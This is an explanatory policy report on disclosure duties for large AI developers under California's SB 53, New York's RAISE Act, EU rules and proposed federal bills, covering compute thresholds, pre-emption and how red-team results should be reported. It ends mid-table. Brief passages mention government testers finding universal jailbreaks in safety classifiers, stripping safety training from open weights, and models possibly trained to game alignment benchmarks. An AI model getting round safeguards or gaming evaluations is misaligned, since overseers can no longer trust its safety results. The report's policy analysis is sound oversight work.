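# Disclosure Requirements for Developers of Large AI Models and for Their Infrastructure Dependencies

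## Background: how large models are built, hosted and regulated

Disclosure requirements for AI developers are legal duties to tell the public or a government body how a company tests its most capable models, what the tests found and what has gone wrong. California has had such a law in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them place the duty on the company that trained the model. Making a model available to users also requires chips, buildings, electricity, cloud services and networks, which other firms often supply. The laws require far less information about these inputs.

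### Weights, training and inference

A large model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. These laws address theft because anyone who copies the file and has the machines to run it can use the model.

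Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer's computers feed the network text, have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compare the prediction with the real one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds, on narrower data or with rewards for good answers, turn the text predictor into an assistant. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in the main run is

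C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction and about four into working out the correction. A model with one trillion active weights and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 10^26 operations, which is about where the American state laws begin to apply.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The weights stay fixed, and each token takes about 2N operations, or two trillion in the same example. This is far less computation than the training run, but it recurs for every token of every request. A training run can stop overnight and resume from a saved copy, but stopping an inference service causes an outage for users who are waiting for answers.

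### From the chip to the user

Suppose an insurer, the business customer, gives its claims staff an assistant built on an outside developer's model. When an employee types a question, telecoms networks carry it, often through a content-delivery provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose servers sit close to users, filter out attacks and pass on legitimate traffic. The question then reaches machines that the developer owns or, very often, rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The cloud provider also supplies storage, log-in systems and the software that assigns work to machines. The machines are in a data centre, whose operator provides the building, power and cooling and may be the cloud provider itself or its landlord. They contain specialised chips, many of them designed by Nvidia and manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan. The developer's software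 has already loaded the model's weights onto a group of these chips, which compute the answer and send it back by the same route.

Google designs chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own Gemini models, so it fills most of the roles in the supply chain. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a customer may have a contract with the cloud provider but none with Anthropic. When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

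The California statute focuses on the developer. It defines a "frontier developer" as whoever trained, or began to train, a model above the computing threshold (a "frontier model"), and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Both definitions apply regardless of whose computers are used.

### Disclosure, licences, standards and audits

Under a duty to disclose, the company still decides whether to release a model. Under a licensing system, it would first need an authority's permission. A safety standard sets what a product must achieve, whether or not anyone reports on it. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's conduct or claims against evidence.

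Actual statutes mix these approaches. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk (which the statute defines, roughly, as the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident). The developer must also comply with what it has published. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that these commitments are legally binding, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. The law therefore contains a safety standard, but each company writes its own. It does not require a company to obtain a licence or hire an auditor, although the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors.

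The argument for starting with disclosure is that policymakers don't yet know enough to choose the right rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) warn that regulating too early may entrench the wrong policies, while regulating late leaves people exposed. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But a company can accurately report a danger and still release the model, and the report may be inaccurate unless somebody checks it.

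Audits are the obvious remedy, but legislators have not settled how to require them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said his colleagues worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied in effect that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. His objection has force, because AI developers have few equivalents of the agreed accounting rules that financial auditors work from.

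### How the rules came about

The first American reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, the protection of their weights and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). A related duty covered large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no statute separately required the reports.

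California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to keep a safety protocol and to undergo yearly independent audits, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside verification and incident reporting.

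SB 53, also Wiener's bill, followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It dropped the earlier bill's audits and bar on release. Its core provisions require developers to publish frameworks and a transparency report for each new model, require them to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect whistleblowers. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual summary of incidents, and the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions still fit.

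Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which is almost identical to California's. New York adds a requirement to register with a new state office, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. Illinois has enacted a third, similar statute, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*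 (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers AI in general and includes a chapter on general-purpose models. Duties for providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps a company can take to show that it complies. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen give the example of Meta, which declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Code is closer to a safety standard than anything in the American state laws, since it covers how companies should evaluate models and how well they must guard the weights.

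South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of systems above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year.

| Measure | Adopted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
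| California SB 1047 | Passed by the legislature in August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Applicable since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Promulgated January 2025 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
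| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Starts in 2027 |
| FCC disclosure standard | Executive order of December 2025 | No sign of a proceeding |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Not adopted | Proposed in Congress, under revision |

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. The Trump administration wants to use pre-emption against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes a patchwork of fifty regimes and calls for a single "minimally burdensome" standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that the order does not itself override any state law. It directs agencies to address state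 laws in several ways, one of which directly concerns disclosure requirements.

Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. "We're going to initiate a proceeding," the chairman, Brendan Carr, said, FedScoop reported. But the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws, and Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found no list in late April. On 22 June Andy Jung, a lawyer writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026), still found none and described the FCC as "in limbo". There has most likely been no FCC proceeding, since a survey of the year's federal moves in Broadband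 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), dated 29 November, doesn't mention one.

The FCC probably could not impose such a standard anyway. Its authority over state AI laws has already been disputed in a separate inquiry, opened in September 2025 and mainly about local obstacles to laying cable, in which it asked whether it should eventually look at those laws too. Its power in that field comes from section 253 of the Communications Act, which covers state rules that effectively prevent telecoms deployment. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, answered that the section could not cover "decisions made by software" unless the FCC meant to regulate the entire economy. The trade group INCOMPAS defended the inquiry on the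 narrower ground that some state laws might restrict the use of AI in running a network. That may well be right, but it gives the FCC no evident power over a law about safety reports on models.

Other parts of the order have had more effect, though not on frontier disclosure laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue states. In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The state agreed to pause enforcement, the court blocked it within days, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement before any judge had decided the underlying questions. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would displace state laws that push companies to distort a model's answers without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement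 on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) observes that state transparency rules can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users. SB 53 does not require developers to alter any output, so the FTC's theory barely applies to it. A challenge is more likely to draw on section 4 of the order, which tells Commerce to look for reporting duties that violate the First Amendment's protection of speech.

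Congress has so far declined to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it paired disclosure of catastrophic risks with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development. Their FRONTIER Act is now the leading House bill. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, subjects that make up most of SB 53. In November Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Senators have also made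 proposals, including a draft by Marsha Blackburn that would override conflicting state laws.

The industry argues for one national rule on grounds of cost. Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent requirements burden small firms most and may drive some services out of a state. His examples, however, were age checks and conflicting definitions of an AI product. The complaint is weaker for frontier disclosure, because the laws cover only a few very large developers and the New York and California texts share most of their definitions. California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and developers could then comply by following the federal rule. Support for a national rule varies among developers. WLF notes that Anthropic has argued for reading pre-emption narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states'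 favour.

Fiefia favors state regulation because states can act faster. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed bar. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address those same risks, so he and the industry are closer on such laws than the panel made them seem. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal move, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

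A federal floor requires someone to decide which of two laws protects more. This is easy when a state sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, but not when its law covers a new subject. If a state required developers to name the cloud companies their models run on, section 9(b) in its original form might well block the law as a new transparency obligation, while Trahan's version would probably let it stand. Section 8 of Executive Order 14365 excludes state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" from the pre-emption that the White House was to recommend to Congress. The drafters may have meant zoning and power supply, but the wording is broad enough for a state to argue that it also covers disclosure.

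## Which developers and models are covered

The American state laws impose duties on a company only if it trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. The company has the full set of duties only if its yearly revenue is also above a threshold. The EU sets a lower computation threshold and has no revenue test.

### The thresholds

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier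 developer if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Because intent is enough, the law covers a company from the start of a training run.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue of any kind counts, so a major oil company that trained a frontier model would immediately qualify as a large developer. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish a frontier AI framework and summarise their risk assessments.

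New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, which required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate text of the amended act repeals the earlier article, and even its statement of legislative intent repeats California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the revenue test is now identical to California's. New York adds a territorial element by applying the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

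Illinois uses the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). South Korea's decree also starts from 10^26 operations. That number comes from Executive Order 14110, whose drafters set it in 2023 just above the largest models of the time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, keeps the model threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers by both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion, and must also be assessed by a licensed independent organisation. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

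A developer can count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law, or the reverse. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, has yearly revenue of $200 million and has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would be large only under the bill. A manufacturer that has also trained one, with yearly revenue of $600 million and $300 million of AI spending over the same period, would be large only in California. The bill's definition of an affiliate also covers only control "through an intermediary", while California's covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording would exclude a directly owned subsidiary, presumably because of a drafting error. All of this may change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

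Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the model's training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter documentation duties, which apply from roughly 10^23 operations under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

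| Law or bill | Training computation | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | "Large": revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
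| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 (a presumption) | None |

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters, or weights, on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, the run needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is 10 per cent below the American threshold. The run passed the EU's threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a ninth of the way through. The developer then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer has a frontier model under all three state laws. If the developer had planned the extra stage from the start, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training.

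The formula counts only active weights because many large models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Using the total number of weights by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

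The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. Writing an answer is inference, which takes a third as much computation per token as learning from it. Suppose the developer in the example had used three trillion tokens of answers. Learning from them would take 9 × 10^24 operations and writing them 3 × 10^24. Counting both brings the model's total to 1.02 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, while counting only the learning leaves it below the threshold at 9.9 × 10^25. The state definitions don't specify whether to count the writing. Including it is the more natural reading, because reinforcement learning cannot happen without the answers, and recital 111 of the EU Act expressly counts the generation of synthetic training data. Few developers will be this close to the threshold, but one that is has an incentive to use the smaller figure, and an outsider would have trouble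 detecting it.

### Hard cases

Distillation is the easiest way to get a capable model under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the model from the example generates one trillion tokens of explanations, and a student with 30 billion parameters learns from those and from nine trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations and generating the explanations takes 10^24. The total is less than 3 per cent of the American threshold, though the student may pick up much of the teacher's skill in the subjects the explanations cover. The teacher's own training would count only if the student were a modification of a "preceding foundation model". That might describe a network the developer made by cutting pieces out of the teacher, but hardly a new one trained from scratch. New York's legislators had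 seen this gap, and the bill they passed in June 2025 included distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. But the final act, as MultiState notes, adopted California's definition of covered models.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's open weights is mostly not covered either. California's definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A company that downloads a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and adds a little training has not used that much itself, even though the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed act, doesn't include the phrase "has used, or intends to use". It covers whoever "trains" a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which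 leaves slightly more room to argue that such a company is covered.

Other drafters have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, here about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. Both tests measure effort, which is a poor guide to danger in this case. Removing the safety training from an open model takes so little computation that no threshold of this kind would cover the person who does it.

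A company can be a frontier developer in California without ever releasing a model, because the definition depends only on training. Only deployment triggers the transparency report, and the statute does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model as deployment. A developer can therefore give outside testers access to a model for months without publishing anything about it, although large developers have some separate duties over internal use. The EU Act attaches its duties mainly to placing a model on the market, so fewer of them apply to a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

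California's definitions contain no territorial limit, and they count making a model available for "modification, copying" as deployment. A Beijing laboratory that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold must therefore produce a transparency report under California law, at least on paper. Its corporate affiliates count toward whether it is also "large", so a unit of a conglomerate easily passes $500 million, while an independent start-up may not. The EU Act expressly applies to providers outside the Union and requires them to appoint a representative inside it. Such rules are hard to enforce in any jurisdiction. A state attorney general can do little to a company with no American office or assets, and weights cannot be withdrawn once they are public. A regulator could far more easily reach the American companies that host the model for others.

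Those hosts have no duties under these definitions. A cloud company that rents out machines, or sells access to a model it did not train, is not that model's developer. If it also trains its own frontier models, as Google does, its duties cover only those models. Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic doesn't give it duties over Anthropic's models, since affiliation requires control. New York's law comes closest to covering hosts, but it binds only large frontier developers. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Although "operate" could describe hosting, a company that merely runs data centres is not a large frontier developer and has nothing to file.

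Executive Order 14110 covered infrastructure directly by requiring reports from anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. No current state frontier law has an equivalent requirement.

### What should trigger a duty

The case for using training computation as a threshold is mostly practical. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large run, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will use. Computation also gives a rough indication of cost. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost around $14 million and 10^26 around $140 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data.

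When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. With a threshold based on computation, companies can usually tell in advance, but verification is hard because most leading developers no longer publish the parameter and token counts that outsiders need to estimate computation.

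The main objection to a fixed threshold is that the relation between computation and danger keeps changing. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train at the start would take 1.4 × 10^25 three years later, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. That is a reason to lower the threshold, since it would otherwise miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch. But chips also become cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise it.

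Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only increase them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to aim for thresholds that include all developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. These instructions would conflict if small models became dangerous, because covering their developers would require lower thresholds. An earlier Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could have put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The European Commission can raise or lower its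 threshold by delegated act, which is the sounder arrangement because the threshold is expected to go out of date.

David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, raised the opposite worry in October about a draft bill that sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The draft, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", he wrote in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He is probably right about the direction, since a run of that size costs $14 million and the price is falling. But his complaint applies to a computation test used alone. If even a 10^25 threshold were combined with a size test like California's, most start-ups would have to do little more than publish a short notice.

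The main argument for looking at a company's size is that large developers can afford the staff to write and test a safety framework. SB 53's preamble lists sparing smaller companies among its aims. Representative Obernolte made the same case for the FRONTIER Act, which he said "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", as quoted in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The objection is that a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. A laboratory with billions in venture funding but no product has no revenue, so California doesn't count it as a large developer, however capable its model is. The FRONTIER Act's spending test seems designed to cover such a laboratory but doesn't, because a developer must also meet the revenue test. Requiring either test instead of both would cover it, but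 would also bring in large companies with modest AI budgets.

Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about. A capability test would cover a capable distilled model and exempt a huge one with no dangerous abilities. It could also cover specialised models, such as those trained only on protein or DNA sequences, which the state laws exclude at any size because they don't meet the legal definition of a foundation model. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it, so the law would have to require testing to determine whether it applies. The developer usually runs the tests, and weak testing understates what the model can do. Companies also want to know their obligations before they pay for a training run.

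The EU's design handles this better than the American ones. The computation threshold gives regulators early notice of a model, the provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. This requires a regulator with enough staff to notice such models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers or models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, but left that to future legislation.

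The precision a trigger needs also depends on the obligation it creates. A company wrongly covered by a disclosure law writes an unnecessary report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. Under that Act, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market. A low threshold is therefore easier to justify for disclosure than for licensing.

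None of the three tests fits duties about infrastructure well. The harm from an outage depends on how many people and organisations rely on the service, and on what they use it for. An outage of a model that was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations but handles admissions for a chain of hospitals may do more harm than an outage of a much larger model with few customers. The EU Act's criteria for designating a model already consider reach, treating 10,000 registered business users in the Union as a sign of high impact on the market. A similar threshold would suit a rule about data centres and clouds better than one based on how the developer trained the model.

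## What regulators need to know about safety tests, and what the rules ask for

The information a covered developer has to report should depend on how officials might use it. They can open an investigation, warn people, demand a fix, delay a release where the law lets them, or recommend changing the law. A vague report may justify a phone call, but officials need far more information to keep a product off the market.

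### From decisions to information

| Decision | What the official needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | What the developer promised, and a fact that doesn't fit the promise | While the records still exist |
| Warn | Which model and version, what it can do, who is exposed and how they can protect themselves | Within hours or days |
| Demand a fix | How to reproduce the failure, which safeguard failed, and how the repaired model does against new attacks | Before and after the repair |
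| Delay a release | How likely and how severe the harm is with the planned safeguards, how sure the testers are, and whether similar models are already available | Well before release |
| Revise the law | Results that can be compared across companies and years, including clean ones, and what the testing cost | Every year or so |

To investigate a developer, regulators need specific commitments more than they need test data. For example, a developer may be about to release a model with unusual skill in biology. If it promised to test whether each new model can help make pathogens, and its report on this one lists no such test, an official has enough to start asking questions. But almost nothing the developer does could contradict a promise only to "evaluate relevant risks as appropriate".

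To check whether a developer has fixed a failed safeguard, officials need the original attack, and someone has to try variations on it. Officials who know only that the safeguard failed can't tell whether the developer has repaired it or just blocked the exact prompts that a tester reported.

Delaying a release is the hardest case, mostly because of timing. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so California's officials may see the test results only when customers do. Even if they saw the results earlier, they would have no power to stop the release. The European Commission has more use for early information because it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

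Legislators need many comparable reports to get the evidence that Singer and colleagues want from SB 53. If five companies run five different biology tests, each with its own scoring, each result is evidence about only one company, and it is hard to identify a trend or set a sensible legal threshold from them.

### Framework, result, evidence and conclusion

A regulator has to distinguish four things that discussions of AI safety reports often conflate. In the biology example, the framework is the general document in which the developer commits to adding safeguards if a model gives novices serious help towards a pathogen. The test result is a finding about one model, in this case that all 300 of the testers' attempts to get such help failed. The evidence for that result is the transcripts, the scoring rules, the settings and the record of any runs that the testers abandoned. The conclusion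 is the developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable and that it can release the model.

A good framework doesn't prove that anyone ran the tests. An accurate result may come from a test that was too easy. Even strong evidence of a low success rate may not justify release if a single success could kill thousands of people.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined what Anthropic had written about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a disagreement that someone who read only the conclusion would have missed. METR could form a view on the threshold because Anthropic had given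 it a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data.

More evidence won't always settle the matter. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. In her view, companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. That seems right for loss of control, but it is less true of misuse, where testers can at least count how often an attack works.

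### What makes a red-team result interpretable

A developer might report that "in red-teaming, the model did not provide meaningful assistance with biological weapons." That sentence could describe a month of work by virologists or an afternoon's work by two generalists, and a regulator would need several more facts to judge how strong the evidence is.

Regulators need to know which version of a model the testers used. Developers often start testing on a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, because the finished model is ready too close to the release date. Later training can add skills or make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so regulators can apply a checkpoint's results to the released model only if the developer explains what changed in between.

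The testers' tools and effort matter as much. A model that fails at a task in a plain chat window may succeed when it can search the literature, run code and try again after an error. If customers will have those tools, testers need them too. Testers also need time and some skill at prompting, because poor prompting makes a model look less capable than it is.

A test with refusals and filters switched on measures how well the whole product resists misuse, while a test with them off measures what the model can do. A regulator needs both, because a model that does well with the safeguards on may be harmless, or it may be dangerous but well filtered. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the filter. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American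 government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The testers found universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Finally, the developer should set the danger threshold before it sees the test result. Otherwise it can see a success rate of 12 per cent and then set the threshold at 15. Few companies would do this consciously, but a team that has worked on a model for a year and has a launch date set will find reasons to treat a borderline score as a pass.

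### How much a clean run rules out

The number of attempts deserves separate treatment, because "no successes" sounds more reassuring than it is. Assume that each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

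p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test records no successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With none in 300, the limit is about 1 per cent. "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in twenty would record no successes. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

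Whether 3 per cent matters depends on who is attacking. Real attackers can try again, as the last column shows.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance, at that rate, that an attacker with 50 tries succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If a developer's framework sets the threshold at a 1 per cent attack success rate, 100 attacks that all fail aren't enough to show that the model is below it. The developer needs about 300. At two hours of an expert's time per attack, that would take one person 15 working weeks, so developers use programs to generate many of the attacks. Automated attacks save experts' time, but they may all miss something that a specialist would think of.

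The assumption of independence often fails. If testers run each of ten prompts ten times, they have 100 attempts. But if the model responds the same way to every repetition of a prompt, those attempts provide only as much information as ten would, and the limit rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent. The formula also covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried, not new techniques invented later.

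Selective reporting is similarly misleading. A model with a true success rate of 3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts. A developer that runs five such series and reports only the best one has a 22 per cent chance of reporting no successes. A regulator therefore needs to know about every series, including those run before a fix.

### What the state laws require

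The disclosure section of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics and leaves most of the substance to the company. It doesn't use the term "red-teaming" and has no rule about attempts, tools or model versions.

| Topic the framework must cover | What the wording leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use |
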